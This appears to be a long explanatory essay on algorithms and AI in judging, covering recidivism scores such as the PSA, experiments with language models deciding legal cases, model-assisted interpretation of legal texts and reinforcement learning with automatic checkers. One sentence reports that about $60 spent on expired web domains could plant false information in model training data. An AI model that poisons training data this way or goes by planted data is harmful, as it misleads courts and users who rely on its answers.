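Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models each predict whether ten past defendants will be arrested again. Model A is wrong about the first and second defendants, and Model B is wrong about the third and fourth. Both are 80% accurate, yet they disagree about four of the ten. A court can't use overall accuracy to choose between the models, even though the choice matters a great deal to those four defendants.

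Models can be almost equally accurate and still make different predictions about the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) called this *predictive multiplicity* in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. On the ProPublica data, they compared the best weighted-sum model with all those whose accuracy was at most one percentage point lower. For 44% of the people, at least one of these models disagreed with the best one. Replacing the best model with a single competitor could change the predictions for over 17%.

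Like the tribunal's eight surviving rules, the recidivism models disagree with one another. But the eight rules all fitted the past decisions perfectly, while the recidivism models all make many mistakes on past cases, and different models are wrong about different people. Even after the designers have chosen the data, the objective and the hypothesis space, many models may remain that are about equally good.

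The choice between them may then depend on a detail that the designers adopted for convenience, such as the PSA's rounding. Owen's 7 points are the lowest total that gives a new-arrest score of 5. If the designers had kept the decimals, a slightly lower weight for any of his four factors could have put him at 4. His result depended on a choice that the designers probably never thought of as a choice about people like him, but this does not mean the formula exercised any judgement about him.

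### Facts without an input

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives a classic example of what a formula can miss. A formula might predict reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The PSA has no input for a defendant's health, address or job, and Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) instructs staff to answer every question from the adult criminal record. Owen's scores would therefore stay the same if he were in hospital and unable to walk.

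In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a money bond. For each magistrate, the researchers found all the small decision trees (short sequences of yes/no questions) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. About 18% of the decisions contradicted the predictions of every one of that magistrate's trees.

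The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of those decisions. Some contained clerical errors, and others turned on charges or custody outside the county. In the rest, the magistrate had used a detail missing from the data. For example, two men faced the same charge of family assault and looked similar in the data, but only one got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and also hit their three-month-old child. Manchanda and colleagues describe all these cases as noise. That is reasonable if the aim is to find each magistrate's usual rule, but how badly someone hurt a baby is relevant in a bail hearing.

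A human judge can take such facts into account, though not every judge does it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who studied 62 judges who could override a risk score. Some did better than the score, and these judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the score often jailed people for having an address in another state, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

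### Old data and new bail practice

A fixed score can also go out of date without any change in the defendants' records. Many places have changed how they treat people before trial, for example by sending reminders of court dates or offering help with transport. A tool built on older data still reflects how often people missed court without that help. In *Danger Ahead*, an article on bail reform, Koepke and Robinson (2018) called the results "zombie predictions" because they bring back risks from before the changes.

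Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates in New York City by 21%. If a court that used the PSA introduced such reminders tomorrow, every defendant's missed-court score would stay the same.

Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, tested the PSA on 7,077 people booked into jail in Multnomah County, Oregon, between June 2023 and December 2025. The table compares their results with the rates Stanford Law School gives for the developers' earlier data.

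| Score | New arrest, developers' data | New arrest, Multnomah | Missed court, developers' data | Missed court, Multnomah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 15.7% | 15% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 23% | 19.1% | 20% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 25.9% | 31% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 48% | 30.1% | 35% | 43.6% |
| 6 | 55% | 32.4% | 40% | 43.2% |

In both places, people with higher scores generally did worse, but the rates were very different. A judge in Multnomah who assumed that a new-arrest score of 6 meant a 55% chance of another arrest would have greatly overestimated the risk, since 32.4% of people with that score were arrested again. The same judge would have underestimated the risk of a missed court date at every score.

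Changes in bail practice may not explain all of this. Multnomah counted only new arrests that led to a jail booking, while Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* also counts arrests by citation or summons. The county's sample may also include people who stayed in jail throughout their case, since release was not one of the three selection criteria. Those people had little chance to miss court or commit a new offence outside. Whatever the cause, people had to count outcomes again to find the difference.

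The AUC is a common measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In Multnomah the AUC was 0.658 for new arrests and 0.633 for missed court dates. These results are ordinary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it can stay the same while the actual rates of new arrests or missed court dates at each score change.

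### Arrests are not the same as crimes

The PSA's designers wanted to help courts protect the public, but they had no record of every crime, so they built it to predict new arrests instead. Police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and they never find out about many crimes. The PSA also predicts missed hearings that lead to a warrant or a similar response. This too is a substitute for what a judge might want to know, because it counts someone who fled the state the same as someone whose bus broke down.

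More data would not reveal the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 out of every 100 released people commit a crime in each of two districts. Police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records contain 10 new arrests per 100 released people in the first and 5 in the second. A model that predicts rates of 10% and 5% predicts arrests perfectly, but it makes people in the first district look twice as dangerous when both groups are equally likely to commit a crime. Each further year of records would appear to confirm that difference.

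Training cannot correct this, because it uses the arrest record as the right answer, just as Samuel's program took the value of extra pieces as given.

People also have to decide which errors matter most. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants in Broward County who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant a similar chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, a tool generally cannot have the same error rates for both groups and also give scores that mean the same thing for both. Someone therefore has to choose between these goals, and the data do not determine which is more important.

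### Comparing scores with judges

To test whether a score predicts better than a judge, researchers need to know what defendants do after release, which they cannot know for defendants the judge kept in jail. The PSA's developers likewise used data only on people whom courts had released at some point. Leaving out the people who stayed in jail can distort a score. If judges jail everyone with a certain record who also seems dangerous, the people they release will make that record look safer than it is. Jailing someone because of an outdated score also prevents researchers from collecting evidence that could have shown the score was wrong.

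Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants, using about 750,000 bail cases from New York City. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 out of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 out of a similar 1,000. The researchers know which of the 900 missed court. They can have an algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of them to jail, then compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge.

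This method cannot cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them. They estimated that their algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. Both estimates come from a simulation in which judges always follow the algorithm.

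The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Following its predictions about whom to release would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. The model probably did better because it learned what the judges usually did and applied it more consistently from case to case than they did, even though all its examples came from them.

That does not make the PSA better than a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues used a much more flexible model, which adds together many decision trees, and courts were not using it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested the PSA in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions.

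Courts also use risk scores as advice, which may have no effect. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they decided at random whether the judge would see the PSA. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges who saw it followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. One trial in one county cannot rule out a small benefit, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the wider evidence similarly concludes that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing.

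The judges themselves may be following simple rules. Manchanda and colleagues set aside the 18% of cases described above. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, one small decision tree then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Removing those cases inflated the match, because they were the ones the models could not explain. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so a rule that always refused would look accurate too. The researchers also reported a measure that corrects for this imbalance, and it was still about 93% for some magistrates.

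The same magistrate gave similar cases the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from facts missing from the data. Still, a defendant's chance of being released without paying bail seems to depend a good deal on which magistrate hears the case.

### What a fixed formula does well

Owen's PSA score does not depend on which judge hears his case, because anyone with the table and his record can calculate the same score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research requires courts to use software for the official calculation, to avoid arithmetic mistakes, and to report the result for each of the nine factors. Owen's lawyer can therefore see that 3 of the 7 points toward his new-arrest score come from the pending charge. If prosecutors had dropped that charge before Owen was arrested, the lawyer can point out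 the error, and Owen's score falls from 5 to 3.

The lawyer can also attack the formula itself by asking why age counts at all or why the cut-off is 23. Loomis could not do this with COMPAS, because nobody outside the company could inspect its formula. Neither that formula nor the PSA's could revise itself while in use. The PSA's formula is open because its developers chose to publish the points, and a simple formula can be kept secret as easily as a complicated one.

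Consistency is also limited because each jurisdiction decides which offences count as violent. The same record could produce a violence flag in one county and none in another. Multnomah County asked a group that included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims' advocates to draw up its list.

Officials can test a fixed formula on thousands of people and know that the next defendant will face the same formula. Lovins and Magnuson found that the violence flag was barely better than chance in Multnomah County, with an AUC of 0.524. About 10% of the people it flagged were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 6% of those it didn't flag. The county had doubted the flag from the start, so its staff calculated it to see how well it worked but left it out of their reports to judges.

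## Language models given cases to decide

The PSA has no input for whether a defendant is in hospital. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes ordinary text as its input, so a lawyer could mention the hospital stay. But the model has no table of points, so nobody can look up how much the stay counted.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text, including statutes, judgments and textbooks, from the words before it. A model trained on thousands of appellate opinions will learn that "affirmed" often follows "the judgment of the district court is". It may also learn which facts and arguments tend to appear in opinions that affirm.

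Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents, so developers train it further on preferred answers. People or other models compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the one they prefer more likely. Some developers also use rewards from an automatic checker. A user can then write a prompt that gives the facts of a case and the relevant law and asks for a decision. The model generates its answer word by word. Most systems choose partly at random among the likely words, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

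The developers and the user set all of this in the specification, but they don't write down a legal method, such as how far to follow a precedent that leads to a harsh result. If the model has such a method, it is an unwritten rule. The pretraining objective is also a substitute, like the PSA's use of arrests, because it rewards the model for predicting what courts wrote, whether or not the courts were right.

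### The war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran looked for such a rule in OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They repeated an experiment in which the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 American federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Law students had also decided the appeal, which came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The question was whether to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision against the defendant. According to Norton and Rapoport's 2025 article in the *ABI Journal*, the judges and the model received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute.

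The experiment varied two things. One version of the file made the defendant sympathetic and another did not, and the precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. That makes four versions. Someone who followed only precedent would decide them differently from someone who followed only sympathy:

| Defendant | Precedent | Follows precedent only | Follows sympathy only |
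|---|---|---|---|
| sympathetic | supports the lower court | uphold | overturn |
| unsympathetic | supports the lower court | uphold | uphold |
| sympathetic | against the lower court | overturn | overturn |
| unsympathetic | against the lower court | overturn | uphold |

GPT-4o came close to what the third column describes. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, and the law students showed a similar pattern. The defendant's portrayal influenced the judges, but the precedent had no detectable effect on them. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, says that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%. It also says that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

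The 31 judges all decided the same dispute, in four versions with about eight judges each, so one judge's vote changes the result for a version by around 12 percentage points. The precedent may also have been weak enough for a judge to reasonably discount. According to a summary of Spamann and Klöhn's work in MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), precedent had no detectable effect "when weak". If this precedent was weak, the judges who gave it little weight were not necessarily ignoring the law, and GPT-4o may have relied on it too much.

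Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" in the first version of their abstract and "no success" in a later one.

When the prompt conflicted with its training here, GPT-4o followed its training. It did not choose a new standard for itself, but a court could not have relied on written instructions to control it.

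Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a human judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge, because it decided much as students did, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because students may be worse than judges at assessing witnesses, running a trial or settling a case and still be better at applying a precedent from a written file. The comparison with students therefore doesn't show whether sympathy improved the judges' decisions.

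A human judge who follows the law reluctantly can also do more than announce the result. Norton said that when binding authority forces her to make a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may announce the ruling from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and she might urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may regret asking for a decision, and suggests they settle. An experiment that records only which side won does not measure these responses.

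### Car accidents under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used choice of law, the doctrine that determines which state's law a court should apply. Legal answers are clearer in this area than in the one they studied before. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case with links to Kansas and Nebraska.

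Half of the design concerned the court's location. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann assumed that this meant the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic. Leaving sympathy aside, the answers they counted as correct were these:

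| Court in | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the correct answer every time. The judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so the human response to sympathy that seemed so important in the war crimes appeal did not appear here. However, Spamann and Klerman reported some bias towards plaintiffs in their own summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023).

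The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* makes clear that Posner and Saran took their assumption about common domicile from the earlier study. In the South Dakota rows, "correct" therefore means consistent with that assumption, and every departure from it counted as a failure to follow the law. But a standard gives a judge some discretion, and a judge who thought that the place of the accident mattered more than the parties' homes might have been using that discretion. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it always read the standard as Klerman and Spamann did.

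Still, discretion probably does not explain all of the judges' answers. Spamann and Klerman found that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to follow the older accident-location rule instead. Some judges also got the answer wrong under Wyoming's rule, which is about as plain as legal rules get. An abstract of Klerman and Spamann's article gives compliance rates of about 77% under the rule and below 50% under the standard. If the two groups were similar in size, the overall rate of 52% would mean that only about a quarter of the South Dakota judges complied. That gap is hard to reconcile with Klerman and Spamann's conclusion that they had "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The overall rate is therefore safer to use than the separate rates for each state.

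Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, but the other models did less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both 50%. A model can score 50% without guessing, and, as with the recidivism models, models with the same score can be following different rules. A model that always applied the law of the accident's location would score 50%, because it would be right in both Wyoming rows of the table and wrong in both South Dakota rows. A model that always chose Kansas would also score 50%, because it would be right only in the first and last rows.

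The human study had also been public since 2022, so the newer models' pretraining data may have included discussion of the case and its intended answers. That would make a perfect score less impressive.

### Where the formalism comes from

Posner attributes the models' formalism to the text they are trained on. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he argued that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, which leaves out the motives and institutional pressures that also shape decisions. A judge who rules for a defendant out of sympathy will seldom give that as the reason. A model that learns to predict opinions therefore learns to give legal reasons, and perhaps to decide as if they were the only ones.

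If he is right, formalism is an unwritten rule that the models learned from judges who do not fully follow it. But opinions also report facts and outcomes. If judges do favour sympathetic defendants, the opinions should contain some trace of this, and a model trained on enough of them could learn the pattern even if no judge admitted to it. Models also learn from far more than opinions, including novels, newspapers and a century of work by scholars who accuse judges of deciding first and finding reasons later. It is also hard to see why GPT-4.1, presumably trained on much the same text, followed the law only half the time in the accident cases.

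Another possible explanation is the later training, which teaches models to follow instructions. An instruction to rule on a case, given alongside the relevant law, seems to be an instruction to apply that law. Katz and Zamir (2026) provide some support for this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while the human participants balanced the two.

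That makes it unlikely that formalism is simply built into the models' architecture, since a network whose architecture made it formalist could hardly drop the rules when asked to do justice. Posner and Saran (2025), however, suggest that the tendency is "deeply embedded in its architecture" in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited. Katz and Zamir also had slightly more success with prompts than Posner and Saran. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, reduced their formalism somewhat, though they stayed far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

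Following instructions cannot be the whole explanation either. *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments about contracts in which one side faces real hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared it, and treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. Giving the same cases to one model before and after its later training would be a direct way to separate the two explanations. If the model were already formalist after pretraining, Posner's account would be much more plausible.

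The simplest explanation is that the models got the law right and many of the judges got it wrong. This fits Wyoming well and would explain why newer models scored higher, but it is less convincing as a general account of how models handle law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The human examiners found "cardinal errors" and said that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

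Those results are from 2025, and models have improved since. The benchmark *JusticeAxis* (2026) compares a model's judgment with three others: a sound one, one that applies the rules too rigidly, and one that uses discretion without a legal basis. The table shows how often each system's judgment came closest to each of the three.

| System | Sound | Too rigid | Ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
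| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

On these cases DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma used too much discretion more often than too little, so the claim that language models are formalists is too broad. Claude more often used too little. The two Qwen rows differ only in set-up. When Qwen could search legal sources, its ungrounded judgments almost disappeared. Its rigid ones rose slightly, though that could be chance. Adding a search tool to make a system more reliable may also change the kind of mistake it makes.

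Both of Posner and Saran's experiments supplied the law and asked a model to apply it, not to make new law. They therefore provide evidence about unwritten rules but little evidence about new results or changed standards. *On (Human) Adjudication*, a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, describes the kinds of case that were missing. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), these include disputes that arise from social or technological change the law did not anticipate, disputes in which it is unclear which side of a legal standard the case falls on even when the facts are settled, and cases where a judge must weigh things that have no common measure. South Dakota's standard might have produced a case of the second kind, but the scoring allowed only one answer.

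### Stronger advocates and better-known companies

A model that ignores a defendant's misfortunes can still respond to other things no designer intended, such as the skill of the lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge has to be open to argument, or a hearing is pointless, but should not simply side with whoever argues best.

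The researchers used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Competent lawyers could reasonably decide such cases either way, so there was no set of correct answers. Four language models of varying quality acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Other models then decided each case after receiving the facts and one advocate's arguments for each side. The researchers chose at random which advocate argued for which side.

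Because sides are assigned at random, the researchers can separate the effect of the advocate from the merits of the case. Suppose a model finds for the appellant in 80% of its decisions on a case, whoever is arguing. The stronger advocate wins 80% of the decisions when it represents the appellant and 20% when it represents the respondent. It represents each side half the time, so its overall win rate is 50%, however one-sided the case is. Anything above that comes from the arguments.

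*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports 24,000 such decisions by 20 models or set-ups. All 20 were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The stronger advocate in a pairing typically won 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time before the least persuadable model and over 90% before the most persuadable.

Some of this is appropriate, because a better advocate may find a better legal argument. Nobody has given human judges the same test, so the models may be no worse. But 90% is high for cases on which appeal judges disagreed, and a litigant who could afford only the weaker advocate would have little reason to be reassured.

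These results look inconsistent with the stubbornly formalist model in the first experiment, but the cases were very different. The file pointed to an answer in the war crimes appeal and the car accident, whereas in a split appeal it points both ways, so the wording of the arguments can matter more. Models may also be consistent on one kind of case but not another. Suttle describes work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that models given the same facts and law on hard questions often reached different conclusions from one run to the next. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found much less variation among models than among people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* similarly compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences differed less.

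Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether irrelevant details change a model's judgment. She gave five models pairs of stories that differed in one detail, and compared the effects with those that earlier studies had found in people. In one story, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student as slightly more moral if the classmate breaks it, even though the damage is not evidence of her character. Liu called this the virtuous victim effect. Her other stories tested halo effects, in which prestige influences an unrelated judgment.

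| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| classmate breaks the student's iPad | moral rating 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| employer in a discrimination case is a prestigious company | damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| embezzler is a doctor and not a receptionist | sentence 8 months longer | from 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
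| expert witness is from Ohio State and not Yale | likelihood of a death sentence 1.5 points higher out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher |

The models were at least as generous to victims as people are, and mostly less influenced by prestige. But they still made a prestigious company pay far more than an ordinary one for the same discrimination. Developers presumably did not want this difference, and no line of code specifies it.

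The study is small, with ten valid answers per prompt and a single story for most effects, and one of its findings is doubtful. People tend to rate a sexual assault victim lower if she had at first consented to intimacy, and Liu reports that the models did not. But only two models answered both versions of that story, and both gave the victim 9 out of 9 each time. Because those ratings were at the top of the scale, only a large penalty would have shown. The variation within a single model is more worrying, with Gemini 2.5 Flash awarding between $20 million and $325 million for the same employment case.

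Models can also differ from people in ways that are hard to guess. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, against 49% for human participants. The models also rated guilt as more likely if the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which hardly affected the human participants. A court that tested a model only for known human biases could easily miss this effect of reporting time.

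### Asking a model what a text means

Judges can also use a model for a much smaller task, such as interpreting a word. In the American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in a separate opinion and called the answers helpful, although the court decided the appeal on another point. Hart's ban on vehicles in the park raises the same kind of question about whether roller skates count as vehicles.

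The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman named this practice "generative interpretation" in 2024. Its appeal is that a model has processed far more ordinary language than any judge or dictionary editor. If a legal text means what ordinary readers would take it to mean, a model's answer might be evidence of that meaning.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein object that the answers are unreliable, because changing the model or the wording of the question can change them, and that nobody has shown that the answers measure what a court needs to know. The second objection is more fundamental. Even if a model answered "yes, landscaping" a thousand times out of a thousand, that would establish only how the model answers, while the policyholder and the insurer are arguing about what their contract means. Later training further weakens the link between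 the answers and that meaning, because it moves the answers away from the text that people wrote and towards answers that raters preferred.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen likewise reject the claim that models will make judging more objective by supplying empirical evidence. A judge who consults a model still decides which model to use, how to put the question and when to stop asking. An insurer with millions at stake could also afford to tamper with the data that models learn from. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a panellist's account of research by Google computer scientists, in which as little as $60 spent on expired web domains was enough to plant false information in that data.

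Defenders of the practice have a good reply to the first objection. A court can treat a model's answer as ordinary evidence, which the other side is free to attack, rather than as the truth. If rewording the question turns "yes" into "no", the opposing lawyer can show this to the judge in a few minutes. Nobody can test a judge's private sense of what "landscaping" means that way. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, add that software design affects how uncritically judges rely on such answers, so better design could reduce the problem.

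Researchers can also partly answer the second objection by comparing models with people. Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel did this for the "reasonable person", whose imagined conduct is the standard in negligence and many other areas of law. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrisome trends. A court can use such a comparison to decide how far to trust a model on questions like those tested. But someone must first survey people, and for a single disputed word a court might then do better to use the survey.

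The parties to a contract could agree in advance on a model to settle any dispute about its wording, as they might agree on an arbitrator. It would then not matter much whether the model's answer matched what ordinary readers think, because the parties would have chosen to be bound by it. This would not work for statutes, because the people a statute binds have not agreed to any model.

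## Training against an automatic checker

An automatic checker is a program that scores an answer as right or wrong without a human. A test suite, for example, runs a piece of code to see if it works, and a proof verifier checks an argument step by step. Mathematicians and programmers often have such a checker, but a court that asks a language model what a contract means does not. Developers use these checkers to train language models as well as to test them. The strongest evidence that trained systems produce new results comes from models trained this way, and so does some of the clearest evidence that trained systems do things their designers did not want.

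Both can come from the same procedure, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, the checker scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored well more likely. A common version compares each score with the average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer is 0.25 below it and becomes less likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. Like AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its games, it can end up with any method that scores well.

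If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and this version of the method doesn't change the model. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves sometimes, which raises the question of whether it learns anything new.

### Does the training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by RLVR with their base models, meaning the same models before that training. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 256 tries, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once, while a model that solves it 0% of the time still has no chance. A large k therefore helps to separate problems a model seldom solves from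 those it cannot solve.

An invented model with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other:

| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 48% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training makes the model about eight times as good when it gets only one try, but much worse when it gets 256, because it no longer produces the rare answers that solved problem B.

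Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single tries from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries.

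A base model might have guessed some of these answers, and a checker that looks only at the final number would accept a correct guess. The researchers therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 of those it gave at least one sound argument. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled the answers it already tended to give. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

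Distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger model, gave a different result. The distilled model beat its base model at every k tested. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it needed examples from another source.

These models were fairly small and had modest amounts of training, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. It beat its base model even when both had many tries, and it learned to solve some puzzles on which the base model had failed every time. It improved least on tasks that the base model could already do well, which may be why studies of familiar mathematics problems tend to find so little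 improvement.

Several papers from 2026 try to explain the disagreement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to a lack of training signal on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of batches of eight attempts contain a correct answer, and if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce. The paper's remedy is a curriculum in which the model practises on easier problems until it occasionally solves harder ones.

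*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it could not solve in 256 tries at the start, but as training went on it lost the ability to solve more and more of those it could. The total number of problems it can solve can therefore fall even though it has learned to solve new ones. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model can still learn from eight failures if the training method penalises each one, instead of comparing it with the average, because the penalties push the model away from what it has been trying.

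A model can also reach a new solution by getting better at the steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at small tasks it can already do, and that the model then combines them into longer arguments it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about six times in a million, so even 256 tries would almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem about 35% of the time.

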